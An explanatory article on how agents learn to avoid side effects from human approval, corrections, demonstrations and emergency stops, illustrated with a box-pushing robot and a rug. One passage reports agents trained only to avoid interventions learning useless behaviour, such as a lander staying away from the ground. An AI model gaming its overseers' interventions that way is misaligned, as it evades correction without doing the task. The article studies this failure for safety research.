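# Teaching an agent acceptable behaviour with corrections and demonstrations instead of approval

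## What an agent has to be told, and three ways of telling it

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which people's reactions and examples shape how an autonomous agent behaves. The agent may be a robot, a vehicle or a language model that uses software tools. Often it already does its assigned task well but lacks information about what else people care about while it works, such as the condition of the floor or of files unrelated to the task. A person can supply that information by approving or disapproving of its actions, correcting it while it acts, or demonstrating an acceptable way to do the task.

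### The box and the rug

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. The room is a 15-by-15 grid, and each action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over a rug on part of the floor dirties the rug, but the designers overlooked this, so the robot takes the fastest route, straight over the rug.

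Suppose the box starts in row 8, column 2, and has to reach row 8, column 14, while the rug covers rows 6 to 10 of columns 6 to 9. Pushing the box straight across takes 12 moves, four of them on the rug. Going round the top of the rug takes 18 moves: three up, twelve across and three down.

The standard vocabulary for such problems comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step. A *state* is what the model records about the situation at one moment. In this example, the state consists of the robot's row and column, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. An *action* is one move. The *reward function* scores behaviour, and the robot tries to maximise its total score. With a score of −1 per move, that means finishing in as few moves as possible. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the robot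 will never visit. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt.

The robot's state includes the surface type, so the robot can register that it is on a rug, but the reward function doesn't penalise it for being there. Including the surface type matters for teaching because feedback can only apply to something the state records. In the box-pushing experiments, the robot generalises from two features, whether it is pushing and what surface it is on, so a lesson about one square of rug carries over to all the others. A robot whose state held only coordinates would find it much harder to generalise in this way.

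The dirt is a *negative side effect*, an unwanted effect of the agent's actions that its model of the task leaves out. Saisubramanian and colleagues formalize this by assigning each trajectory in each environment a probability that the side effect occurs. Their learning methods deal with a simpler case, in which a single action in a single state causes the damage immediately. This case includes dirt on a rug but not wear that shows only after a hundred crossings.

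A side effect is *avoidable* if some policy completes the task with no chance of causing it. Dirtying the rug in the example above is avoidable because the 18-move route doesn't cross it. If the rug stretched from wall to wall, the side effect would be *unavoidable*, since every route to the goal would cross it, and the robot could at best cross as few squares as possible. A side effect counts as avoidable even if the only clean route takes ten times as long, though the owner might prefer some dirt. For this reason, the same researchers let the user set a *slack*, the amount of performance on the main task that the robot may give up. In the invented room, a slack of six moves is enough for the robot to avoid the rug completely.

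A more careful designer would sometimes have included the rug, but *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) gives reasons to expect gaps anyway. Side effects are hard to foresee, companies deploy the same system in settings unlike the ones they tested, and people differ in what they mind. One robot vacuum cleaner locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. In Boston, seagulls that refused to move stopped self-driving cars. The rule against hitting obstacles was sound, but the cars lacked the information that they could edge forward and startle the birds, which developers added later.

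### One exchange of each kind

*Approval feedback* is a yes-or-no verdict on an action or a trajectory. If the robot presents a state and an action, such as "row 8, column 5, pushing the box, move right", and the person disapproves, the robot has evidence against that move in that state but none about which other move would be better. In the simplest version, it also doesn't learn how bad the dirt is.

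For a *correction*, the person watches the robot follow its usual route. At column 5, when it is about to push the box onto the rug, the person stops it (the *intervention*) and names a better action, "up" (the correction). The robot moves up to row 7 and resumes its old policy. If that policy pushes right whenever doing so is among the fastest options, the robot heads for the rug again at row 7 and at row 6, and the person has to correct it each time. From row 5 the way is clear, so the detour takes three corrections, all of them "up". The person has to watch the whole run to give them. When every available action does some harm, the person names the least harmful one.

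An intervention can also be used on its own. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat an emergency stop as a separate kind of feedback, a choice between halting the robot where it is and letting it continue. Pressing the button at column 5 tells the robot that standing still is better than what it was doing, but the robot still has to find the way around the rug itself.

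A *demonstration* is a complete example of doing the task acceptably. The person takes the box three squares up, twelve across and three down, and the robot records all 18 moves. Nobody mentions the rug, so the robot can learn about it only from the person's choice of a longer route when a shorter one was open.

The exchanges also differ in who chooses the situation that the feedback is about. In the approval scheme of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent chooses it by drawing state-action pairs at random. The invented room has 225 squares, and the robot can be pushing the box or not and can move in four directions, which makes 1,800 pairs. Only 80 of these put the box onto a square of rug, so about one question in 22 would concern the problem. Many others would concern corners of the room where the robot never goes, though random questions do eventually reach every corner.

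With corrections, the agent's own behaviour determines which situations the person gives feedback on. Every intervention falls on the route the robot would really have taken, so none concern irrelevant squares, but the robot gets no feedback about the far side of the rug until its policy leads there. With demonstrations, the person chooses the situations, and a person doing the task properly stays away from trouble. The 18-move example therefore contains no rug squares, only places where everything went fine.

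These pairings depend on how the teacher sets up the exchange, and researchers use the same words for different set-ups. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have the person demonstrate a single safe action in each of several states selected by the robot, so the agent chooses the situations instead of the teacher. Approval can also be given live, while the agent acts, and then the agent's behaviour determines the situations, as it does for corrections. Much work in robotics treats a physical push on a robot arm as the correction, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving objects in the scene instead of the robot. When reading an experimental result, it helps to check who picked the situations before relying on the label.

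### Approval and comparison

People often confuse approval with a related kind of feedback, the *comparison*, in which a person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. This is partly because the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" could cover any of the exchanges above. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that choices between pairs have become so common that many people take the phrase to mean learning from preferences.

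Approving clips and comparing them require different judgements. Suppose the robot crosses four squares of rug in one clip and only one square, at a corner, in another. Someone asked to approve or reject each clip may well reject both, but someone asked to compare them picks the second, and the robot gets no sign that the second is also unacceptable.

The usual mathematics makes the same point. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, whose method did much to establish comparisons, assume that a person's chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 depends on the total rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ of the two clips:

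$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two totals. If each square of rug carries a penalty of 5 and nothing else counts, the clips score −20 and −5. Scores of −15 and 0 would predict the same choice, but a score of 0 would mean that the second clip did no damage. Comparisons can therefore rank behaviours without showing which ones are acceptable. An approval verdict shows whether a behaviour is acceptable by a particular person's standard.

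Treating a comparison as approval can introduce errors. In the ranking format that Anand and Saisubramanian describe, the person picks the safer of two actions and the robot marks that one as acceptable, even if both dirty the rug.

Larian and colleagues model a correction with the same formula as a comparison, setting the corrected trajectory against the one the robot produced. But the person supplies the better option in a correction, while both candidates in a comparison normally come from the agent. If the agent never proposes a route round the rug, a person comparing its candidates can't choose one.

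### From copying pilots to ranking text

An early example of imitation is ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. It learned to steer a vehicle from camera images, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) counts it among the first well-known successes of the approach. *Learning to Fly* (Sammut, Hurst and colleagues, 1992) applied imitation to a flight simulator. Three people each flew a fixed flight plan 30 times while the simulator logged their control actions, about 90,000 events in all. A second program then turned the logs into decision trees, which flew the plane as an autopilot.

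*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to choose the actions seen in demonstrations. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, report that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data. They attribute this to the clone's rules, which map situations to actions without representing the goal those actions serve.

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent infers the goal from observed behaviour by looking for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first methods and identified the central difficulty, that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. A detour round the top of the rug, for example, could reflect a dislike of dirty rugs or a liking for row 5. Abbeel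 and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to tasks such as driving, where an expert can show the right balance of speed, distance and comfort more easily than write it down as a formula.

All of this requires somebody who can do the task. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) is motivated by cases where nobody can, or where learning how would take too long, such as piloting a simulated helicopter or controlling a robot with more joints than a simple controller can handle. In its system, TAMER, a trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval with a button or a spoken word. The agent learns to predict those signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The trainer only needs to be able to tell good behaviour from bad, not to program or perform the task, which largely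 explains why approval became a common choice. This feedback also works when the trainer can see that something went wrong but can't say exactly what.

Christiano and colleagues pointed out that an agent built on deep neural networks may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score. They trained a separate model to predict human judgements and used it to score the agent's behaviour. They also asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long instead of giving scores, which people found easier in some domains. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer each question, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Comparing can be easier, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), because it is hard to say whether one isolated action is good when a simulated body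 moves in ways no human body does.

Developers later used the same methods to train language models. For InstructGPT, described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 training prompts, then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000. They also rated the quality of the finished models' answers, mainly as a test. Training therefore still began with demonstrations, and comparisons were used afterwards to refine the model.

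Saisubramanian and colleagues note that people may struggle to approve or disapprove an action in isolation, because one move reveals little about what the agent is doing overall. For example, a push to the right at column 5 looks harmless to someone who cannot see where the box is going. Metz and colleagues object that choosing between two outputs is a very limited way to communicate. They give the example of a household robot that has to learn where its new owners keep things and which of its habits they dislike. The owners can show it the right cupboard with one demonstration, but guiding it there with yes-or-no judgements could take a great many.

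More detailed feedback takes more effort to give, though, so Anand and Saisubramanian's robot requests it sparingly, in the states where it expects to learn most, and relies on easier kinds elsewhere.

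## Deciding what each response means to the agent

When the person stops the robot at column 5 and says "up", the robot's designers must already have decided what that word adds to the training data. They could treat it as a judgement on one move or on all four, as evidence that one route is better than another, or as an action to copy. They face the same decision for approvals, demonstrations and the long stretches in which the person does nothing, and a poor decision can teach the robot something the person never meant.

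### Labels on single actions

The most literal method attaches a penalty to each state-action pair. Saisubramanian and colleagues give acceptable actions a penalty of 0 and unacceptable ones a fixed penalty $k$, because a person who approves, corrects or demonstrates doesn't state exactly how bad the harm is. They set $k$ to the largest penalty in the problem, which is 10 for box pushing. A regression model predicts penalties for situations where nobody gave feedback, and the robot plans again using those predictions.

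For approval, the robot records 0 if the person approves the action and $k$ if not. Under *strict* approval the person rejects every action that has a side effect, and under *lenient* approval only those with a severe one. Suppose pushing the box over a doormat does mild harm, with a penalty of 5, and pushing it over a silk rug does severe harm, with a penalty of 10. A strict person rejects both and the robot records 10 for both, so it has no reason to choose the doormat if it must cross one of them. A lenient person rejects only the rug, so the robot records 0 for the doormat and treats it like bare floor. Anand and Saisubramanian add *annotated* versions of approval and correction, in which the person also names the severity, so the robot can record 0, 5 or 10.

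When the person corrects the robot, the robot records 0 for the action the person named and $k$ for every other action in that state, including actions it never tried. If the person lets an action pass, the robot records 0 for that action only.

For demonstrations, Saisubramanian and colleagues use a rule called *demo-action mismatch*. The robot compares each demonstrated action with the one its own policy would have taken in the same state, rather than copying the person. It gives its own action a value of 0 where the two agree and $k$ where they differ.

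This rule can go badly wrong on the 18-move detour from the invented room. A robot that pushes right whenever that is among the fastest options disagrees with the person three times, in rows 8, 7 and 6 of column 2, where the person pushes up. Each time, it records a penalty of 10 for pushing the box onto column 3, which is bare floor. The other 15 moves match and get 0. If the robot generalises only from whether it is pushing and what surface it is on, these labels average to a penalty of about 1.7 for pushing over bare floor, and none of them concerns the rug. An equally short demonstration that stayed in row 8 as far as column 5 and then turned up would have put all three penalties on moves that dirty the rug.

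A small example shows how many of these labels are guesses. A state has four actions, each independently acceptable with probability one half. If the agent asks about one action and the person disapproves, the rule writes one label, which is true, and each of the other three actions still has a one-half probability of being acceptable.

A correction shows that the action the person stopped is unacceptable and the one they named is acceptable. But the rule labels all four actions, and its penalties for the other two are guesses. Each guess is wrong half the time, so the average correction adds one false penalty. This assumes that the person names a habitual move without considering the others. If they looked at all three alternatives and picked at random among the acceptable ones, each guess would be wrong 5 times in 14.

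A demonstration shows only that the action the person took is acceptable. If the agent would have done something else, the mismatch rule penalises the agent's action. That label is again a guess, since two people can do the same task properly in different ways, and it is wrong half the time.

Where harm is rare, guessing "unacceptable" is wrong well over half the time. At column 5, pushing the box down or left keeps it on bare floor, just as pushing it up does. Each correction there adds three penalties, two of them false, so the three corrections in the detour add six false penalties. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the rule introduces bias when a state has several acceptable actions. The false labels do little damage in the state where they arose, because the robot now knows an acceptable move there. They do more damage when the regression model applies them to other states,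 where "down" may be the only acceptable way round.

### Choices among alternatives

A second approach avoids verdicts on single actions and treats each response as a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, ask two questions about any response: which options did the person have, and what robot behaviour does each option stand for? They call the options the *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$ and the translation into behaviour the *grounding function* $\psi$. The person then follows the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which makes better options exponentially more likely:

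$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}$$

Here $c^*$ is the option the person chose, $r$ is a candidate reward function, and $\psi(c)$ is the trajectory that option $c$ stands for. If an option stands for several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The agent starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability of the person's choice under that candidate, and rescales the results so they add up to one. With two options and $\beta = 1$, the formula is the one Christiano and colleagues use for comparisons.

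The off button shows why the grounding function is necessary. A reward function scores trajectories, so it has no score for a button press. Designers therefore have to translate both pressing the button and leaving it alone into trajectories, as shown in the last two rows of the table below.

*INQUIRE*, by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, is a system that selects which kind of feedback to request. It represents each response as a set of accepted trajectories and a set of rejected ones. The table gives its rules, except for the two off-button rows, which come from Jeon and colleagues.

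| Response | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The trajectory the person picked | The other trajectory |
| Demonstration | The demonstrated trajectory | Every other trajectory from the same start |
| Correction | The person's improved trajectory | The agent's original trajectory |
| Approval | The agent's trajectory | Every other trajectory from the same start |
| Disapproval | Every other trajectory from the same start | The agent's trajectory |
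| Pressing the off button | Standing still from that moment on | The trajectory the agent was about to complete |
| Not pressing it | The trajectory the agent was about to complete | Standing still from that moment on |

The agent computes the probability of a response by summing $e^{\beta r}$ over the accepted trajectories and dividing by the same sum over both the accepted and rejected trajectories.

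The row for approval is the most questionable. It gives approval the same meaning as a demonstration, that no other trajectory is better. Someone who approves the 18-move detour and later a 20-move one therefore contradicts themselves, although both routes leave the rug clean. The row for disapproval is too loose, because the accepted set includes routes that dirty even more of the rug. Jeon and colleagues propose a different reading, based on studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner relative to their expectations. In their reading, approval ranks the robot's trajectory above the one the person expected, and disapproval ranks it below. A person could then approve the detour on the first day and disapprove of it a week later, after coming to expect better.

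Corrections also have more than one possible choice set. The table compares the improved trajectory only with the original, so in the four-action state the agent learns that "up" is better than "right" but nothing about "down" or "left". That avoids the two guesses but, as noted earlier for comparisons, "better than the original" doesn't mean "acceptable". Jeon and colleagues describe a stronger reading for a physical push on a robot arm. The choice set contains every push the person could have given, and the grounding function bends the planned path smoothly through the new point while keeping its two ends fixed. The agent then assumes the chosen push was better than all the others, which is reasonable for a careful adjustment but not for a hurried shove.

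A computer can't list every alternative to a demonstration, so designers have to pick a sample to treat as rejected. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, pair each demonstration with random behaviour, which worked better in their simulations than pairing it with other imperfect attempts. Mehta and Losey instead compare the person's input with trajectories close to it. Nearby trajectories look more useful for teaching about side effects. A randomly moving robot hardly ever delivers the box, so comparing its behaviour with a demonstration mostly teaches the agent to deliver the box. A route one row lower than the demonstration also delivers the box, in two fewer moves, and differs mainly in touching the rug.

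The choice set is usually implicit, so designers assume it without observing it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse. Suppose a chair blocks the way round the bottom of the rug, but the robot's map doesn't show it. The person has to go round the top, and the robot, believing both ways were open, infers that they prefer the top.

### Copying the person's action

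Designers can also skip the question of what the person values and apply behavioural cloning to the actions the person gave. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes two main uses of an intervention. An agent can learn from the fact that it happened, as evidence that the preceding behaviour was poor, or from the corrected trajectory that follows. Direct imitation takes the latter as its target and adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce

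$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the person's action in state $s_i$ and $N$ is the number of corrections. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use this loss for corrections, together with a second one that predicts when the person will step in.

In the four-action state, a correction becomes a single target, "up". Raising the probability of "up" lowers that of the other three actions, because the probabilities add up to one, but the robot doesn't mark any of them as harmful. This avoids wrongly marking "down" and "left", but it also leaves the robot with no penalty for "right" to use in planning. If something blocks the way up, this target gives the robot no reason to avoid the rug.

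An agent that imitates a person also copies the flaws in that person's actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in three manipulation tasks. About 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps were interventions. Scored by a value function trained on task success, the corrections were worse than both the actions of a well-trained reference policy and people's demonstrations. In the same states as the corrections, the robot's policy at the end of training chose actions that scored at least as well.

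The reason may be a difference in approach rather than incompetence. Both the people and the final policy succeeded in about 70 to 80 per cent of attempts, and the researchers think they often pursued different solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right. A policy that has to copy one grip while its own experience favours the other can receive conflicting training signals. Their method therefore adds a small reward for corrected actions, as a hint about what to try, instead of relying on copying alone. However, the value function measured only task success, so it would also give a lower value to a slower move that a person deliberately chose to protect a rug. The result is a reason not to treat a correction as the best possible action, but it provides little evidence about whether people's corrections are acceptable.

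### What silence means

The person does nothing during most of a run, so deciding what silence means affects more steps than any other decision. The labelling rule for corrections treats silence as approval and gives an uninterrupted action a penalty of 0. This can greatly reduce the expert data needed. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) turns both the moments when a driver takes over and the moments when the driver doesn't into constraints on the learner's estimates of value. The system learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute of driving.

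Silence means only that the person preferred staying silent to their other options. Suppose a robot carrying a box is about to dirty a rug by crossing it, and the person can only let it continue or switch it off. Letting it continue shows that they would rather have a dirty rug than a box abandoned halfway, but they may still care about the rug. Their silence would be better evidence of approval if they could also have told the robot to do something else.

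Effort matters as well. Korkmaz and Bıyık model a person who steps in with probability

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \bar{Q}(s) - c\big)$$

where $Q(s,a_h)$ is the value of what the person would do, $\bar{Q}(s)$ is the value they expect from the robot's next action, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a harmful action is worse than the person's own by 1 unit, a harmless one is equally good, and the robot begins by thinking either equally likely. If intervening costs nothing, silence lowers the probability of harm from 50 to 24 per cent. If the effort is 3, the person would hardly ever step in over 1 unit of harm, and silence lowers it only to 49 per cent. Recording a penalty of 0 in that case would be close to making the answer up.

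The formula uses what the person *expects* the robot to do, because in this model the person has to decide whether to respond before seeing the action. If they trust the robot to turn before it reaches the rug, they stay silent until it is too late, and a robot that takes silence as approval learns that crossing the rug was fine.

People also tolerate small errors. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) describes experiments with teachers who correct only errors above a set threshold. In one environment the learner's error fell close to zero, but in two others it levelled off at around 20. The remaining errors were below the threshold, so the teachers stopped correcting them and the learner couldn't improve further.

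People may also be judging progress over several steps rather than single actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's actions had almost the same relative quality just before an intervention as at other times, but that progress had stalled or reversed over the steps before an intervention. If so, the agent can infer little about an action from the person's silence, and the action under way when the person steps in may not be the one at fault. Their tasks had no side effects to guard against, however, such as damage to a rug, and a person watching for a visible side effect may well react to a single action.

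Loftin et al. (2014) found in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that trainers follow different strategies, and that some use a lack of feedback to signal whether an action was right. If a trainer only praises, for example, silence means "wrong". A learner that worked out its trainer's strategy learned faster than one that treated feedback as plain numbers.

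The inference is most dangerous when the agent's only objective is to avoid interventions. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study agents that receive −1 for each emergency stop and 0 otherwise. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids being stopped. If the supervisor stops only one particular bad action in one state, many policies avoid being stopped, including useless ones. In one test, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and an agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. They address this by keeping the new policy close to one that already has some competence at the task. The box-pushing robot is partly protected from this failure because it keeps its original reward for finishing quickly.

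Counting silence as approval is reasonable when the person was watching, could see the harm, had an easy way to object and had agreed to object to it. If any of these conditions is in doubt, leaving the action unlabelled or giving it little weight is safer than recording a penalty of 0.

### How far to trust the person's choices

The parameter $\beta$ in the Boltzmann-rational model determines how strongly the agent reacts to each of the person's choices. At $\beta = 0$, the person picks at random, so their choices carry no information. In the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option. Larian and colleagues note that every response then becomes a hard constraint requiring the accepted trajectory to score at least as high as the rejected one.

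Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that each square of rug takes 5 points off a route's score and that the rug doesn't matter. Each move takes off 1 point either way. The person replaces the straight route, which crosses four squares of rug, with the detour. If the rug matters, the straight route scores −32 and the detour −18. If it doesn't, the straight route scores −12 and the detour still scores −18. With $\beta = 1$, this one correction makes the robot 99.8 per cent sure that the rug matters. With $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes 69 per cent sure.

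Now suppose a person who does mind the rug compares the same two routes and presses the wrong key. The robot's probability that the rug matters falls below one in a million with $\beta = 1$, but only to 23 per cent with $\beta = 0.1$, and in that case a couple of correct answers would reverse the drop.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that this asymmetry is general. If the person never errs, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their choices whatever $\beta$ the agent assumes. If the person does err, the probability of the mistaken choice under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. A higher assumed $\beta$ also makes the agent more confident, whether or not it is right. They conclude that a designer who can't estimate $\beta$ well should guess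 low.

They also tested setting $\beta$ to a default of 1. In simulated grid worlds, they first collected five responses for each of four reward functions the robot already knew, and fitted $\beta$ to those responses. The fitted value gave much better results than the default when the simulated person was very noisy, and did nearly as well as the true value. It also helped with some systematic errors, such as short-sighted planning. It didn't help when the simulated person was over-optimistic about what would happen, because a single noise level can't represent errors that are always in the same direction.

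Using one $\beta$ for all feedback types causes a related problem. Someone steering a robot with an awkward joystick may give poor demonstrations but still compare two clips almost perfectly. If the shared $\beta$ suits the comparisons, the robot treats every slip of the joystick as intentional. If it suits the demonstrations, the robot gives too little weight to reliable comparisons. Jeon and colleagues therefore give each type its own $\beta$ when they multiply the probabilities of different responses together. Fitzgerald and colleagues use a single value of 20 for all four of their types, which does less harm in their experiments because simulated teachers gave the answers. The value 20 means little outside their system because $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

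Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls were deliberately slippery to make demonstrating hard. Fitting $\beta$ separately improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a wrong $\beta$ then also leads it to request the wrong kind. Even setting $\beta$ too low can then hurt learning, since a robot that underestimates how reliable people's comparisons are may not ask for them when they would help most.

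Seven people is a small sample, and the calibration requires them to act as if they had a reward function that someone else chose. For the box-pushing robot, that could mean asking the owner to steer it round some marked squares, with a stated penalty for each one it hits, and counting how often it hits one.

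## How much each kind of feedback tells the agent

### Counting bits

Suppose a robot has eight candidate trajectories and assigns each the same probability of being the best. Information theory measures how much the robot learns in *bits*, and feedback that halves the number of equally likely possibilities provides 1 bit. A demonstration from a person who never makes mistakes reduces the eight possibilities to one. That takes three halvings, so the demonstration provides 3 bits.

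The robot could instead pick one trajectory and ask, "Is this one the best?" One time in eight the answer is yes, which is also worth 3 bits. The other seven times it is no, which leaves seven possibilities and is worth only 0.19 bits. On average the question yields

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8 + \tfrac{7}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{7} \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

The robot could also ask whether a trajectory is acceptable. If half of all trajectories are acceptable, yes and no are equally likely, so either answer provides 1 bit of information, the highest average possible for a yes-or-no question. But the robot learns only whether that trajectory is acceptable, not which trajectory is best.

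How much a correction tells the robot depends on how good the replacement is. Suppose every ranking of the eight trajectories is equally likely, the robot proposes one at random, and the person accepts it only if it is the best. If the person always replaces a rejected proposal with the best trajectory, the robot gains 3 bits of information. If they replace it with a randomly chosen better one, the robot gains 0.74 bits, of which 0.54 come from learning whether the proposal was the best and 0.20 from seeing the replacement.

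Some of these figures depend on the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, a demonstration of the best one provides 10 bits, and an answer to "Is this one the best?" provides about 0.01. Approval of a trajectory that has a 50% chance of being acceptable still provides 1 bit.

The assumption that only one trajectory is acceptable matters most for teaching acceptable behaviour. Suppose instead that the robot knows four of the eight are acceptable but not which four, and the person demonstrates one of the four at random. There are 70 possible sets of four, and 35 of them contain the demonstrated trajectory. The demonstration halves the possibilities, so it gives the robot 1 bit, the same as a verdict on a trajectory the robot picked at random. The table below shows the same calculation for other numbers.

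| Acceptable trajectories out of eight | Bits from one demonstration | Bits from one approval verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

A demonstration tells the agent more than approval does when few trajectories are acceptable, and less when most are. A robot that already does its job well but occasionally causes side effects may be closer to the second case.

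The table also assumes that the person picks at random among the acceptable trajectories. Someone in a hurry picks the fastest acceptable one, so the robot can conclude that every faster one is unacceptable. If the demonstrated trajectory is the fourth fastest, the demonstration also gives the robot the equivalent of three disapprovals. The robot can therefore learn about the rug from the 18-move detour, which never touches the rug, provided it is right that the person was trying to be quick.

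Finally, the calculation assumes that the person never makes mistakes. If one demonstration in five mistakenly shows one of the other seven trajectories at random, the value of a demonstration in the one-best case falls from 3 bits to 1.7. If one approval verdict in five is wrong, the value of a verdict falls from 1 bit to 0.28. Approval therefore loses a larger share of its value at the same error rate, though the two kinds of feedback rarely have the same error rate.

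Ghosal and colleagues measured the same quantity, how much a response changes the robot's beliefs on average, for simulated people who follow the Boltzmann-rational model. Comparisons changed the robot's beliefs more than demonstrations did when the simulated person acted very poorly, but less when the person was more rational, even though $\beta$ was the same for both kinds of feedback. This is probably because a person's error rate depends on how much the options differ in value as well as on $\beta$. A robot can offer a comparison between two very different trajectories, which even an erratic person will usually get right, but someone giving a demonstration has to choose at every step, often between actions of nearly equal value.

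### Feedback as constraints on the reward

A real robot has far too many trajectories to list. Larian and colleagues therefore count which reward functions the feedback rules out. They describe each trajectory by its totals on a few features and score it by a weighted sum of those totals. In the invented room, two features are enough: the number of moves and the number of rug squares crossed. The straight route has 12 moves and 4 squares, and the detour has 18 moves and none. If a person who never errs replaces the straight route with the detour, the weights must satisfy

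$$18\,w_{\text{move}} \;\ge\; 12\,w_{\text{move}} + 4\,w_{\text{rug}}$$

If each move has a weight of −1, the penalty for each square of rug must be at least 1.5. Every response produces one or more such inequalities, and each inequality rules out the weights that violate it. The volume of weights that satisfy all of them measures *reward ambiguity*, the range of reward functions still consistent with the feedback.

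A comparison, a correction or an emergency stop adds one inequality. A demonstration adds many, because the person's action at each step has to be at least as good as every alternative there. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves around a rug and has unknown weights for being on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. Their example comparison rules out a liking for the rug but gives no information about the goal, because both routes end there. The demonstration rules out a liking for the rug, a liking for dirt (some alternative routes graze the rug) and a dislike of the goal (some alternatives never reach it). The correction rules out the first two but not the third, because every possible correction still ends at the goal.

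Larian and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld with two features. When they drew five responses of one kind at random, demonstrations left the least ambiguity about the weights, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. They then varied the number of responses from 1 to 20, with 100 random draws at each setting. A single demonstration left only a narrow range of weights, and more demonstrations changed little. A single comparison left a wide range, but 15 or more came close to demonstrations. The ambiguity left by corrections and emergency stops levelled off at a much higher level.

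With unlimited feedback, the order from most to least informative becomes comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. The invented room shows why demonstrations rank below comparisons. Taking the detour shows that the person would make at least 1.5 extra moves to avoid each square of rug, but the detour is the best route whether the true figure is 2 or 200, so repeating it doesn't help. Comparisons can narrow the figure down. Suppose it is 4. The person picks a clean route of 26 moves over the straight route, but picks the straight route over a clean one of 30 moves. Those two choices show that the figure is between 3.5 and 4.5.

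Comparisons can rank two bad trajectories against each other, while a demonstration only ranks the best trajectory above the rest. Corrections can also rank imperfect trajectories, but only ones that start from the same place. An emergency stop only compares a trajectory with a shortened version of itself, so it gives no information about anything the robot wouldn't have encountered on that trajectory.

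The evidence for the two orders differs in strength. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than unlimited feedback of any other single kind they study, as long as the other kind doesn't already imply every ranking. The order of the remaining three comes from one gridworld. They also say comparisons overtake demonstrations as the number of responses grows, but in their measurements demonstrations were still ahead at 20 responses. The five-response order is probably the relevant one for someone with an afternoon to teach a robot.

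The analysis leaves out plain approval. Jeon and colleagues interpret approval as ranking the robot's trajectory above the one the person expected. Under that interpretation, each verdict would add one inequality, as a comparison does. But to express "good enough", the analysis would also need a minimum score for an acceptable trajectory, which the robot would have to learn too.

### What one room cannot reveal

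Some ambiguity remains however much feedback the person gives. In a room without a rug, every route crosses zero squares of rug, so no feedback can reveal the penalty for crossing one. If a room has a vase on every square of rug and nowhere else, the robot can't find out whether the person is protecting the rug or the vases, because every route that avoids one avoids the other.

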